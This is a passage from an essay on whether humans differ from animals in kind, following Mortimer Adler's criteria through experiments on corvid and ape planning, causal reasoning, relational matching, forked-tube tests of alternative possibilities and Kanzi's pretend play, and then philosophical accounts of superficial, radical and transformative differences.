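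The jays might have learned to associate one compartment with hunger and stored food there for that reason. To rule this out, Raby and colleagues gave them peanuts for breakfast in one compartment and dog kibble in the other. The jays then tended to store each food in the compartment where it would not be served. Hunger alone cannot explain this, but a bird could do the same by following a rule to store each food where it has usually been scarce.

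An animal that has just eaten a lot of one food prefers another. Sérgio Correia and colleagues (2007), and later Lucy Cheke and Nicola Clayton (2012), used this to make jays want one food while storing and a different one when they came back. The birds adjusted what they stored to what they would want later. If this is right, jays anticipate a change in what a food is worth to them, which the rats in the incentive learning experiments did not. However, the jays had been through the storing and recovering before, so they could draw on experience of what they had wanted at recovery.

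Suddendorf and Corballis replied that jays, which live by storing food, may have evolved a special way of learning about their stores. Rats have a similar specialised ability, since they learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours after they ate it. The jays' specialisation would explain why they can provide for tomorrow's hunger and perhaps for nothing else. But a bird that acts for a hunger it does not feel still contradicts the hypothesis that no animal can do so. Suddendorf and Corballis can keep the hypothesis only by stressing that it concerns flexible anticipation across many kinds of need.

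A more serious problem is that the results have not been reliable. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the breakfast experiment did not work with Canada jays, another species that stores food. The review *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* accepts that scrub-jays and Eurasian jays have provided clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but adds that critics dispute whether the methods show foresight and that some findings have failed to replicate. It also reports that squirrel monkeys passed another test of the hypothesis, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. The evidence that some animals can provide for a need they do not feel is therefore suggestive and rests on a few small experiments.

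The hypothesis is also hard to apply to humans. People who shop when they are hungry often buy too much, so our present needs affect how we provide for the future. Kabadayi mentions this as one of the disputes about the hypothesis. A fair comparison would measure how far each species can set its present state aside, and the difference could well be one of degree.

### Apes outside the laboratory

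Animals in the wild have better reasons to plan than animals in cages, but an observer cannot control what they have learned. Karline Janmaat and colleagues (2014) concluded that wild chimpanzees plan their next morning's breakfast. The females they followed in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast left their nests earlier when they were going to eat figs, which other animals soon finish. A chimpanzee might do this by waking up hungry and remembering where the figs are, without having prepared the day before. The females also tended to build their nests on the way to these fig trees, which is better evidence of preparation, although they may already have been heading there when night fell.

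Wild chimpanzees carry tools to food that is out of sight. Carel van Schaik and colleagues (2013) compared the direction of male orangutans' long calls with their later routes and found that the males appear to announce where they will travel the next day. A male that calls in one direction in the evening and travels that way in the morning has kept to a direction overnight. He may have had a destination in mind, or he may have been following a route he habitually takes at that season.

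Osvath (2009) described Santino, a male chimpanzee at a Swedish zoo who collected stones and piled them near the visitors' area hours before anyone arrived, then threw them when people came. He also broke pieces of cement off his enclosure to use as missiles. Later he hid some of his missiles under hay, which Osvath and Karvonen (2012) interpreted as an attempt to catch visitors off guard. Santino prepared his missiles before there was anyone to throw them at, so he comes closer to refuting Adler's claim about tool-making than the apes that made sticks in front of a row of grapes.

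Osvath also argued that Santino's mood when he gathered stones differed from his mood when he threw them, which would count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. The objection to the raven study applies here too. If Santino found throwing stones at visitors satisfying, conditioned reinforcement may have made stones worth collecting. That explains the piles of stones well enough, but it explains less easily why he hid them. Because Santino is only one animal and nobody controlled what he had learned, experiments would be better evidence, and his case is a good reason to run them.

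### What may still be uniquely human

One version of the claim that only humans prepare for the future is false, because apes and ravens take an object in one place, keep it for hours and use it in another. This is true even if Lind is right about how they learn to do it. An argument that they lack foresight therefore has to address the process behind the behaviour, as Lind's does. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is less well supported than it was in 1997, but experiments with jays have not produced a refutation that other laboratories can reliably repeat.

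No experiment has shown that an animal imagines itself in a future event. Tulving thought that such imagining comes with a particular kind of consciousness, in which the event feels like part of one's own life. Researchers have no agreed way to detect this in a creature that cannot describe it. Human planning does not always require it either. Someone who buys milk on Saturday because the shop closes on Sundays can act on general knowledge without picturing Sunday's breakfast. So if a crow passes a spoon test, it may be planning much as people often do, but we still would not know whether it can imagine itself in the future.

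Suddendorf and Corballis (2010) have therefore asked for stricter tests. The animal should face a new problem and have only one trial, so that it must rely on its memory of a particular event. It should prepare at one time and place and benefit at another, and it should succeed in more than one area of life. Children have passed a test of this kind. Boeckle and colleagues consider New Caledonian crows prime candidates for it, but their crows needed at least 20 trials to learn the routine before the test began.

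## Whether animals represent hidden causes and alternative possibilities

The crows that chose a tool for a device they had recently seen were thinking, at most, about something they could see again. Adler reserved conceptual thought for objects that nobody could ever perceive, so he could accept all the results with saved tools and still hold that animals differ from humans in kind. A harder test for his view is whether an animal can think about something that has no appearance. The force that pulls a falling apple down is one example. Another is the relation of sameness, which holds between two red squares as well as between two blue triangles. A third is an outcome that didn't happen, such as tails when a coin has landed heads.

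Some hidden causes could be perceived if they were in view. Alex Taylor and colleagues (2012) let New Caledonian crows feed beside a hide, from which a stick sometimes poked out near the food. The crows were warier afterwards if they had not seen a person enter the hide and leave it. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows attributed the stick's movement to the person. Critics objected that every crow had experienced the two conditions in the same order. Even if the crows did work out who had moved the stick, they had inferred a cause that they could otherwise perceive, because the person was only out of view.

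### The trap tube

In *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000), Povinelli reported a long series of experiments on how chimpanzees understand tools. He concluded that they learn a great deal about how objects look and move but have no concept of unseen causes such as gravity and force.

In one experiment, chimpanzees had to use a stick to push food out of a clear horizontal tube with a trap, a small well in the middle of its floor. The food lay to one side of the well. A push from the end nearer the food knocked it into the well, while a push from the far end sent it out safely. Only Megan, the chimpanzee who also lifted boxes for Povinelli, learned this reliably. Povinelli then turned the tube over so that the well was above the food and could not catch it. Either end would now have worked, but Megan still put the stick in at the far end. Povinelli inferred that she had learned a rule about where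 to put the stick without understanding why it worked.

However, Megan's rule still got her the food, so she had no reason to drop it. Francisco Silva and colleagues (2005) found that adult humans also tended to avoid a trap that could no longer catch anything. Mulcahy and Call (2006) suspected that apes find it awkward to push food away from themselves, so they let ten apes rake it in instead. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap when it worked and ignored it when it was upside down. But these three failed when they had to push the food, so they could use whatever they understood about the trap only when raking.

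Jennifer Vonk, a psychologist who worked in Povinelli's laboratory, thinks people often misread his conclusions. In *Twenty Years after Folk Physics for Apes* (2020), she writes that Povinelli found a large overlap between chimpanzees and humans, since both can predict events from connections they observe. But the chimpanzees seemed unable to infer unobservable forces and did not look for explanations when something unexpected happened. In an experiment by Povinelli and Sarah Dunphy-Lelii (2001), chimpanzees and young children tried to stand blocks on end, and one block kept falling over for a reason they could not see. Children often turned it over and felt it, as if looking for the cause, but the chimpanzees did not.

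Some of the best evidence that apes understand causes comes from experiments with noise. Call (2004) hid food in one of two cups and shook them. Apes chose the cup that rattled. Some also chose correctly when he shook only the empty cup, even though this drew their attention to the wrong cup. The apes did much worse when the food did not cause the noise, such as when he tapped on the cup that held it. If they had only linked sounds with rewards, tapping should have been as useful as rattling. Sceptics can answer that captive apes have often heard food rattle but have seldom heard anyone tap on a container of food.

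Völter et al. (2016), in *Great apes and children infer causal relations*, tried to avoid this problem by using a machine that was new to the animals. The machine gave a reward, with lights and a tone, when someone put in the right object. The experimenters picked the right objects at random, so an ape could not tell from past experience which would work. The apes watched two objects go in, with different results, and then chose one to use themselves. All the species except gorillas used the pattern of results to choose.

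This is evidence that apes can learn about causes by watching, without first being rewarded for their own actions. But the apes could see which object went in and whether the lights came on, so they could have learned that one object works without supposing that anything happens inside the machine. The experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that apes understand nothing about causes than against Povinelli's narrower claim about unobservable causes.

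### Relations between relations

In 2008 Povinelli, Derek Penn and Keith Holyoak published *Darwin's Mistake*, which extended the argument from causes to relations in general. They accepted that animals notice perceptible relations, such as one stick being longer than another. They argued that only humans reason about relations between relations, which depend on the role each thing plays, not on how it looks. For example, a spider is to a fly as a lion is to an antelope. The spider and the lion look nothing alike, but each hunts the other animal in its pair.

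The standard animal test is called relational matching. An animal sees a pair of identical shapes (AA) and has to choose between BB and CD. Neither choice contains an A, so the animal cannot match the shapes themselves. The right answer is BB because its two shapes have the same relation to each other as the shapes in AA. If the animal sees EF instead, the right answer is CD.

Some animals pass tests of relational matching. Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to match cards that were identical in some way, and the crows then did well on relational matching without being rewarded for learning it step by step. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson (2011) found that six of 29 baboons learned the task, though only after many thousands of trials.

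Penn and colleagues had already explained how an animal could pass without comparing relations. It might respond to how much variety there is in each display. Researchers measure this variety as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of the display made up of shape i. AA and BB each contain only one shape, so their entropy is 0. CD is half one shape and half another, so its entropy is 1. An animal that matches uniform displays with uniform displays, and mixed ones with mixed ones, will always be right.

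Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001) trained two baboons to match displays of 16 pictures by whether the pictures were all the same or all different. The all-different displays had an entropy, a measure of variety, of 4 bits, and all-different displays with fewer pictures have less. The baboons did worse when the displays contained fewer pictures. Two identical pictures are just as much "the same" as sixteen, so a baboon that had grasped sameness should not need so many.

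The chimpanzee Sarah, whom Premack trained to use plastic shapes as words, is harder to explain in this way. In 1981 Premack and colleagues reported that she could complete analogies between household objects. For example, when shown that a lock goes with a key, she chose a can opener to go with a can. A key and a can opener look quite different, and the variety in each pair does not reveal the answer. A later analysis suggested that Sarah had solved analogies between geometric figures by counting how many features changed, but this would not have helped her with the can. Knowing which tool people use on a can does not fully explain her choice either, because Premack also offered her wrong answers that went with the can in other ways. Sarah is good evidence against the claim that no animal can reason this way, but she was one chimpanzee with years of training in symbols.

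### A tube with two exits

Preparing for two possible futures seems to involve a simpler relation. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf tested children and apes with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The experimenter dropped a reward into the top, and it could come out of either branch. Participants who put a hand under each exit were sure to catch it, whereas those who covered only one would catch it half the time.

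*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future* explains why this task is useful. The event happens a moment later in the same spot, so the child doesn't have to imagine another place. The two outcomes are equally likely, and covering the second exit takes almost no effort. A child who uses one hand is therefore unlikely to have judged the other outcome too improbable to prepare for.

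Seed and Dickerson, in *Future thinking*, report that two-year-olds did not consistently cover both exits, but most older children did. Four-year-olds generally used both hands from the start. The apes did about as well as the two-year-olds. Some covered both exits on a trial and then went back to using one hand. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, report that in three such studies, five of 14 apes and monkeys covered both exits at some point without training, but all five later went back to covering one. They could evidently make the movement but did not seem to grasp that it guaranteed the reward.

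An animal that covers only one exit may still be able to think of more than one outcome. Seed and Dickerson point out that chimpanzees and young children sometimes expect food to fall straight down even when it goes into a slanted tube, so they may not understand tubes well. They also describe an experiment by Sarah Beck and colleagues in which a toy mouse ran down a forked slide. Most children aged three to five did not put mats at the bottom of both branches, although they could say where the mouse would have ended up if it had gone the other way.

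### One guess or two possibilities

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey (2020) proposed an explanation for why some children cover only one exit. A child might imagine the marble coming out on the left and treat this as what is going to happen. If it comes out on the right, she can imagine something different next time. She never needs to think that it might go either way. To think that, she would have to keep both outcomes in mind, mark each as merely possible, and understand that only one will happen.

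An experiment with three cups can distinguish these two ways of thinking. An experimenter hides one grape in cup A and, behind a screen, another in either B or C. The child may then pick one cup. A child who understands that the second grape could be in either B or C should always choose A, which is certain to hold a grape. A child who imagines the second grape in B and treats this as fact will think A and B equally good and choose A half the time. A child who picks at random will choose A a third of the time. Many three-year-olds choose A only about half the time or a little more, as Leahy and Carey's account predicts for a child who makes a single guess.

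Chimpanzees have not done well on tasks that test reasoning about possibilities. Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, let chimpanzees choose between a place that had to contain a reward and one that only might, and the animals' choices were inconsistent with such reasoning. Three-year-old children do better in a different version, where they choose between a container that is certain to give them the toy they want and one that may not. Whether a child seems to understand possibilities therefore depends a good deal on the test.

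### Two ropes and two platforms

Jan Engelmann and his colleagues thought the forked tube was a poor test for chimpanzees, which do not naturally catch things in their open palms. In *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2021), the experimenters put a piece of apple in one of two containers on separate platforms. A single rope ran through a loop on each platform, and both ends reached into the chimpanzee's room. If the chimpanzee pulled both ends together, it got both containers. If it pulled only one end, it got one container and the rope's other end slid out of reach.

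Six chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when the containers were opaque than when they could see the apple inside. Nine others, tested only with opaque containers, pulled both ends more often when they had not seen where the apple went. They were also less likely to open the second container if they had found the apple in the first, which suggests they did not expect food in both.

Engelmann and colleagues argued that only a chimpanzee that represented both possibilities at once would act in this way. That claim is too strong, because an ape might feel unsure where the apple was and take whatever it could reach, much as someone who has lost her keys tips out her handbag without listing the places they might be. The apple was also already in one of the containers, whereas with the forked tube nobody knows which way the reward will go until it falls.

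In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) tested how chimpanzees respond to uncertainty about the future. Fifteen chimpanzees each faced two tilting platforms with food on both. A person dropped a stone down a tube to tip one platform and steal its food, but the chimpanzee could prevent this by holding the platform steady. The stone could land on only one platform when the tube was straight, but on either when it was forked. The chimpanzees steadied both platforms on 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one.

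The chimpanzees understood at least where the straight tube led. When they steadied only one platform under it, they kept both pieces of food 86% of the time. Under the forked tube they did so 47% of the time, as we would expect if they were guessing, and they did not improve significantly over the trials.

Redshaw and Suddendorf objected that the chimpanzees also steadied both platforms on about half the trials with the straight tube, when doing so was pointless. On the first trial, almost as many chimpanzees steadied both platforms with the straight tube as with the forked one. Redshaw and Suddendorf also noted that there were now two pieces of food to protect. A chimpanzee could want both pieces without considering that the stone might fall on one side or the other. A forked tube pointing at both pieces might simply have drawn its attention to both.

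Engelmann, Völter and colleagues accepted in their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, that the second exit might have drawn attention to both platforms. They said their rope experiment did not have this weakness, because the chimpanzees in it usually stopped searching once they had found the apple. They also said that the forked tube requires an animal both to realise that the reward may come out on either side and to think of a way to deal with this. Their chimpanzees had practised holding two platforms before the test, so they did not have to invent the solution. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) similarly think that three-year-old children are limited mainly in the plans they can represent, rather than the events.

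Practice may explain why the chimpanzees did better, but they were also competing with a person and protecting food in front of them, which may have motivated them more than the chance to catch something new. Engelmann and colleagues changed all of this at once, so we cannot tell which change mattered.

Another experiment suggests that awkward movements do not fully explain poor performance on the original task. Redshaw and Suddendorf summarise a study by Megan Lambert and Mathias Osvath (2018) in which chimpanzees covered both tubes on 24.4% of trials when they knew a reward would come down each, but on only 3.4% when a single reward would come down one of them, even though the movement was the same. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future* reports the same kind of difference in children.

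### Chimpanzees and elephants at the tube

The best evidence that chimpanzees can manage the original task comes from a later experiment at Ngamba Island, the Ugandan sanctuary where Engelmann and colleagues ran their platform test. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026), 11 of 21 chimpanzees covered both ends of an upside-down U-shaped tube at least once in their first 18 trials alone. Four did so on at least half of these trials, and one did so on all 18. Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues had expected chimpanzees to fail alone and do better in pairs, with each animal covering one end, but pairs shared the tube on only 12 of 684 trials. When tested alone again after the paired trials, eight chimpanzees covered both ends at least half the time.

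Warren and colleagues had trained the chimpanzees to catch food from a straight tube but had not trained them to use both hands, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chimpanzees can only prepare for one outcome. However, some of them may have learned to use two hands in earlier experiments at the sanctuary. An animal might also put one hand under each hole simply because it has two hands and there are two holes. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that some children may pass for this reason too.

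Elephants did worse, though an elephant has to scoop a single trunk under both exits. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, tested 12 of them. One female, Nammei, covered both exits on 89 of the 299 trials she did alone, and none of the others did so more than eight times.

These results do not settle whether any animal understands that one possibility excludes the other. Redshaw and Suddendorf think that animals may represent alternative possibilities without understanding this. They cite recordings from the rat hippocampus in which activity switched between two possible paths several times a second. A rat could represent going left and then going right without representing that it must do one or the other. This seems a more likely explanation than an inability to represent alternatives at all, since it is consistent with both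 Warren's successful chimpanzees and the poor results in other tasks.

### Weighing one clue against another

A chimpanzee that learns that it guessed wrong also has to deal with an alternative to its guess. O'Madagain et al. (2022) let apes form a belief about which of two rewards was bigger and then showed them evidence against it. The apes stopped to look for more information before choosing. This suggests that they noticed the conflict, though they might also have looked again just because the evidence surprised them.

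Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, went further by giving chimpanzees two clues of different strength. 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes a rattle from a shaken box as a weak clue and a direct view of the food as a strong one. The chimpanzees generally followed the stronger clue, even when it came first.

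A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. A chimpanzee could keep a running score for each box, adding more for a glimpse of food than for a rattle, and choose the box with the higher score without considering why it believes the food is there. The most complicated experiment is relevant to this objection because, as Schleihauf says in ScienceAlert, the chimpanzees changed their minds when the reason for their belief was "defeated". For example, a rattle stops being a reason to expect food if it turns out that a stone made the noise.

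An ape that gives up a belief in such a case has to lower an earlier score as well as add scores up. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represented the evidence explicitly and reflected on it. That conclusion is reasonable, but learning that a box contains a stone could also lower the box's appeal directly, without any thought about the earlier rattle. In either case the chimpanzees were looking for food, which they could perceive. The experiment challenges Adler only if they were also thinking about the support that a clue gives to a belief, because that support can't be perceived.

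### Kanzi's pretend juice

Pretence requires an animal to keep track of an object while knowing that it isn't there. The bonobo Kanzi had learned to communicate with lexigrams, printed symbols that stand for words, and could respond to spoken English. In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) tested him with a pretend tea party. An experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to tip it out of one of them, and asked him where the juice was.

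Kanzi tended to point to the cup that was still supposed to contain juice, and he did the same with pretend grapes. Particle.news' *Bonobo Kanzi Shown to Track Pretend Objects in Rigorous Science Study*, a news summary, puts his accuracy at about 68% to 69% on unrewarded trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two cups. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice 77.8% of the time, which suggests that he didn't believe the pretend juice was real.

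Bastos and Krupenye conclude that Kanzi could form "secondary representations", meaning that he could represent how things might be and keep this separate from how they were. Antonio Osuna Mascaró, an animal cognition researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), called the study one of the clearest experimental demonstrations of this ability in another species. But Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard University, told Live Science in *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that it would be "a big leap" to compare Kanzi with two-year-olds, who routinely invent pretend games. Kanzi had only followed pretence that a human had started.

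His training limits how far the result applies to other apes. It let him understand the question and point to an answer, so an untrained ape might fail only because it misunderstood what the experimenter wanted. The training may also have given him the ability itself, since people had talked to him and played with him for most of his life, and symbols let a speaker refer to absent things. Bastos and Krupenye therefore claim only that the capacity is within the potential of "at least, an enculturated ape", meaning one raised among people and their customs.

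They add that the capacity probably goes back six to nine million years, to an ancestor that bonobos share with humans. But if Kanzi acquired it through his training, that ancestor might have had only the potential for it, and possibly no wild ape has ever had it. Kanzi died in March 2025, but Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to study apes without his upbringing and language training.

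The result is a problem for the view that animals can think only about what is in front of them. It is less of a problem for Adler, because the pretend juice represented real juice, which Kanzi had seen and tasted.

### Whether any experiment could exclude perception

Povinelli thinks the usual experiments cannot settle the dispute, and Vonk agrees that "no amount of controls" will separate the two explanations. An experimenter can only show an animal things it can perceive. If a chimpanzee works out that a box is heavy, it must have done so from something it saw or felt, and a critic can always say that it responded to that cue without having a concept of weight.

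Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2019) nearly avoided this problem in a study of what apes understand about seeing. They used a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some apes learned at close range that they could see through it, while others were given a barrier that really was solid. All of them then watched films in which someone moved an object while a person was behind such a barrier. The apes that had been unable to see through theirs tended to look towards the place where the object had been, as if they expected the person to search there. Both groups saw the same films, so nothing visible in them can explain the difference. A critic would have to say that the apes had learned how an individual behaves behind such a barrier, without understanding what that individual can see.

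A similar experiment could test ideas about causes. A chimpanzee might learn by lifting boxes that the blue ones are heavy and the otherwise identical red ones are light. It could then choose a box to hold down a lid, to tip a balance, or to put on a shelf that breaks under a heavy load. If it chose correctly on its first attempt at each task, no single rule about appearance would explain its choices. A critic could still suggest a separate learned rule for every task, so the experiment would not rule out a perceptual explanation. But we likewise credit a physics student with an idea of gravity because that one idea explains her answers about apples, tides and satellites better than a list of unrelated habits does.

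An animal that represents alternative possibilities should cover both exits when both are open, and only one when it learns that the other is blocked. It should also prefer a guaranteed reward to a merely possible one, and do all this across tasks that look different, without practising each one. Redshaw and Suddendorf note that nobody yet knows whether even children who do well on one of these tasks do well on the others. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that researchers who disagree should design the tests together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. This would at least prevent either side from inventing a new explanation after seeing the data.

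Adler could accept that the chimpanzee succeeded in the experiment with boxes and say that it had felt the weight of each one. His examples, justice and infinity, are harder to test. An ape might punish a thief or protest at getting a smaller share, but anger about food it could see might explain either response. Nobody has found a way for a creature without language to show that it is thinking about infinity, so an animal's failure to show such a thought is weak evidence that it cannot have one.

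## What would make the difference one of kind

If experiments showed to everyone's satisfaction that chimpanzees never think about anything imperceptible, chimpanzees and humans would differ in kind by Adler's definition. People could still disagree about how deep the difference went. A block of ice can't be poured the way liquid water can, for example, but both are the same substance.

Adler (2011) gave three possible answers in *The Question About Man*, a reprinted chapter of his 1967 book. Humans may differ from animals in degree, superficially in kind, or radically in kind. He called the question "mixed" because scientists have to find the facts and philosophers have to work out which answer those facts support.

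### Superficial and radical differences

Adler calls a difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference of degree produces it. For example, people can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but all three consist of the same molecules, which move differently in each. He calls a difference in kind radical if it comes from something that one thing has in its make-up and the other lacks.

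If the human brain's greater size and complexity explain conceptual thought, humans differ from animals only superficially. Adler accepted that this could be so even if only humans have an intellect. He also hesitated to give any other example of a radical difference, because he expected someone to find an underlying difference of degree. He wondered whether Broca's area, a brain region involved in speech, might make the human difference radical, since he believed other animals lacked it. Neuroscientists have since identified a corresponding area in apes and monkeys, so it is a poor candidate.

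Adler's main reason for thinking the difference radical was philosophical. In *Presentation on Intelligence* (Adler, 2014), the text of a 1993 talk, he assumed that every material thing is particular. The concept of a triangle is universal, because it covers all triangles, so he concluded that the intellect that forms it must be immaterial. But a particular thing can stand for many others. A road sign with a deer on it is one piece of metal, and it warns drivers about any deer. Adler would reply that the sign means something only because people with concepts read it. That is true of signs, but it does not show that a brain state also needs a reader. Adler admitted in the talk that he might be wrong.

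In his Aspen lecture, Adler argued that neither neurologists nor zoologists could settle whether the difference is radical. Neurologists can show that thought requires a brain, which everyone accepts, but they can't show that a brain is enough. John Lilly was then trying to talk with dolphins, whose brains are nearly as heavy as ours relative to their bodies. If he succeeded, Adler said, brain size would prove important, but dolphins might have an immaterial intellect too.

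Adler thought a machine could settle the question. A person and a machine would answer typed questions from behind a screen. If the questioner could do no better than guess which was which, Adler thought we would know that matter can think and that the human difference is superficial. If machines repeatedly failed this test, a radical difference would become more probable but remain unproven.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test of this form. Questioners held five-minute typed conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Adler had promised to treat success as decisive, so anyone who accepts his test now has a strong reason to call the difference superficial. Five minutes is short, however, and a machine might converse fluently without conceptual thought.

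### When more of the same becomes something new

Planning offers a simple example of a threshold. A planner with three options at each step has 3 × 3 = 9 plans to compare if it can look two steps ahead, and 3⁵ = 243 if it can look five steps ahead.

Now suppose that only one five-step route leads to food, that the planner cannot undo a wrong turn, and that it can recognise the right route only when the food is within its look-ahead range. A two-step planner has to guess the first three steps, and will get all three right once in 27 attempts on average.

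| Steps the planner can look ahead | Plans to compare at the start | Chance of reaching the food |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 in 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 in 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 243 | Certain |

Each extra step the planner looks ahead triples its chance of finding this food on its first attempt, until at five steps it no longer has to guess. Only the five-step planner can reliably succeed on its first attempt, so by Adler's definition it differs from the others in kind. The difference is superficial, because it comes from looking one or more steps further ahead.

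An animal that can plan five steps ahead has an advantage over one that can plan fewer only if the food is within five steps. If the food were six steps away, both would have to guess. By contrast, when water freezes, it becomes hard and brittle and expands, whatever anyone wants to use it for. Greater reach alone is therefore a weak reason to say that human planning is of a new kind.

A better reason to call the difference one of kind would be that people plan in a different way. Someone planning a trip abroad treats "get to the airport" as one step and works out the details later, so she can plan months ahead by comparing a few options instead of thousands of sequences of footsteps. An animal that could not group steps in this way would differ from people in how it plans as well as in how far ahead. But Gruber's crows may have grouped steps in a similar way when they used one tool to get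 another.

Several graded abilities can also combine to produce something that is either present or absent. Two people who agree to dig roots by the river tomorrow have to remember the river, imagine being there and tell each other what they have in mind. If neither can communicate the plan, they have no agreement, rather than a weaker one. Suddendorf (2013) gives an explanation of this sort in *The Gap*. He thinks humans stand apart because they can build complex scenarios in their minds and are driven to share them.

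If animals have all the component abilities to a lesser degree, Adler would call the resulting difference superficial. It could still be important, as the difference between water and ice is to a ship's captain.

### Whether reason is added or changes the rest

Adler's distinction concerns what causes a difference in kind. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), and Matthew Boyle ask instead how much of the mind the difference affects.

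According to what Boyle calls an additive view, people perceive and want things much as other animals do, and can also reflect on what they perceive and want. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward describes additive theorists as treating reason as a distinct "layer" over the skills a creature uses to deal with its surroundings.

Boyle (2011), in *Essentially rational animals*, rejects this view. He begins with a remark by the eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who thought humans differ from animals in how all their powers are directed, not in having stronger or additional ones. Boyle argues that rationality "transforms all of our principal mental powers" and so makes human minds different in kind.

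Suppose a woman sees a dark cloud and takes an umbrella. An additive theorist can say that she sees the cloud as a chimpanzee might, and then considers whether it is a reason to take the umbrella. For McDowell and Boyle, her seeing already involves her ability to use concepts and give reasons. On their view, she sees the cloud as something she could mention if asked why she expected rain, and her wish to stay dry is also a human kind of wish, because she can ask whether it is worth acting on.

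Boyle (2016), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, raises two problems for the additive view, both modelled on objections to Descartes's separation of mind and body. The first is how reason could interact in the right way with perceptions and desires that are independent of it. An additive theorist might say that evolution and learning have fitted them together. Boyle would find this insufficient, because the sight of the cloud should give the woman a reason to expect rain, not just cause her to expect it. The second problem is why she should think of the animal that sees and wants things as "I" instead of "it". An additive theorist can answer that one living creature sees, wants and reasons, but this does not explain how she knows that.

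The transformative view has its own problem. *Essentially rational animals* uses the word "perception" for both humans and animals, but *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a critique, argues that animals either perceive in precisely the sense that we do or do not perceive at all. It would be absurd to say that a hawk does not see the mouse it catches. Boyle could answer that fish and dogs both breathe, though in different ways. But we can explain that difference by describing how gills and lungs work, and he would have to explain as clearly how human seeing is different, apart from what people can go on to do with what they see.

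The two views can lead to different conclusions from the same experiment. If people and rats both stop working for a food that has made them ill, an additive theorist can conclude that they share a goal-directed system. Boyle can accept the result and still say that wanting food is a different thing in a person, who can ask whether she ought to want it.

### Descent by small steps

Darwin's followers argue against every difference in kind. They say that humans and chimpanzees evolved from the same ancestor by small steps, that each step changed a trait only in degree, and that the two species therefore differ only in degree.

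Biological continuity does not rule out a difference of kind, because many small changes can add up to the complete loss or gain of a trait. Hens lay eggs and cows do not, although both descend from animals that laid eggs. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock (2012), in *The Anthropological Difference*, also argues that continuity allows for qualitative differences between humans and other animals. A long line of extinct creatures connects humans to chimpanzees, and each generation may have differed very little from its parents, but a living chimpanzee need not have a little of everything that humans have.

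According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Adler's 1967 book counted a difference in kind as real only if nothing could lie between the two things. This stricter requirement makes this reply harder to use. Whole numbers such as 6 and 7 meet it because no whole number lies between them, whereas there is always another fraction between two fractions. If intermediate cases are possible but happen not to exist, the difference in kind is only "apparent", and Adler treated it as one of degree. The reviewer suggested that explorers might find a lost tribe of Neanderthals with the abilities of bright four-year-olds. The mere possibility of such a tribe would make the difference between humans and other animals only apparent.

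Adler's requirement is too strict to be useful in biology. Some snakes keep their eggs inside their bodies until the young are ready to be born, which is intermediate between laying eggs and giving birth as cows do, but we do not usually conclude from this that cows lay eggs to a very slight degree. The reviewer also thought that apparent differences in kind could still be important, because people classify things partly according to their own interests.

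Continuity is a better argument against a radical difference. Adler accepted that if humans differed radically from animals, natural causes could not explain their origin, and he thought an open-minded person would then have to consider an act of God. Evidence that human minds evolved naturally is therefore evidence against a radical difference in his sense. This evidence is less of a problem for Boyle, who could say that reason transformed perception and desire gradually. He would then have to explain what a half-transformed desire is like, much as Davidson had to account for a child partway to thought.

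Glock looks for several differences in the capacities on which human societies depend, rather than a single essence that every human has and every animal lacks. He connects these differences with language. This approach avoids the problem of newborn babies, who lack many of these capacities but still belong to a human society.

### Moving the criterion

Defenders of a difference in kind also face the suspicion that they choose a new criterion whenever an animal meets the old one. Adler replaced the old claim that only humans make tools with the claim that only humans make tools for remote contingencies, and he later narrowed his claim about naming to names for things that cannot be perceived. In his essay on the "animalists", reprinted by The Great Ideas Online, he wrote that the research on chimpanzee "speech" left the question "exactly where it was".

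Dropping a criterion can be reasonable. A doctor who finds that two diseases both cause a fever may look for another symptom to tell them apart, without doubting that they are two diseases. Adler could likewise say that tools and names were only signs of conceptual thought, and that some turned out to be poor ones. But he also held that one trait is enough to make a difference in kind, and that further traits only make us more certain of it. By that reasoning, he should have become less certain each time he had to give up a trait.

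The suspicion is fairer when someone has stated a test in advance and ignores the result. Adler had proposed testing whether chimpanzees could learn a name from a description, and Premack had already reported that Sarah learned "brown" this way. Yet in *Intellect* Adler wrote that no chimpanzee had ever done so and predicted that none ever would. He needed at least to explain why Sarah's case did not count.

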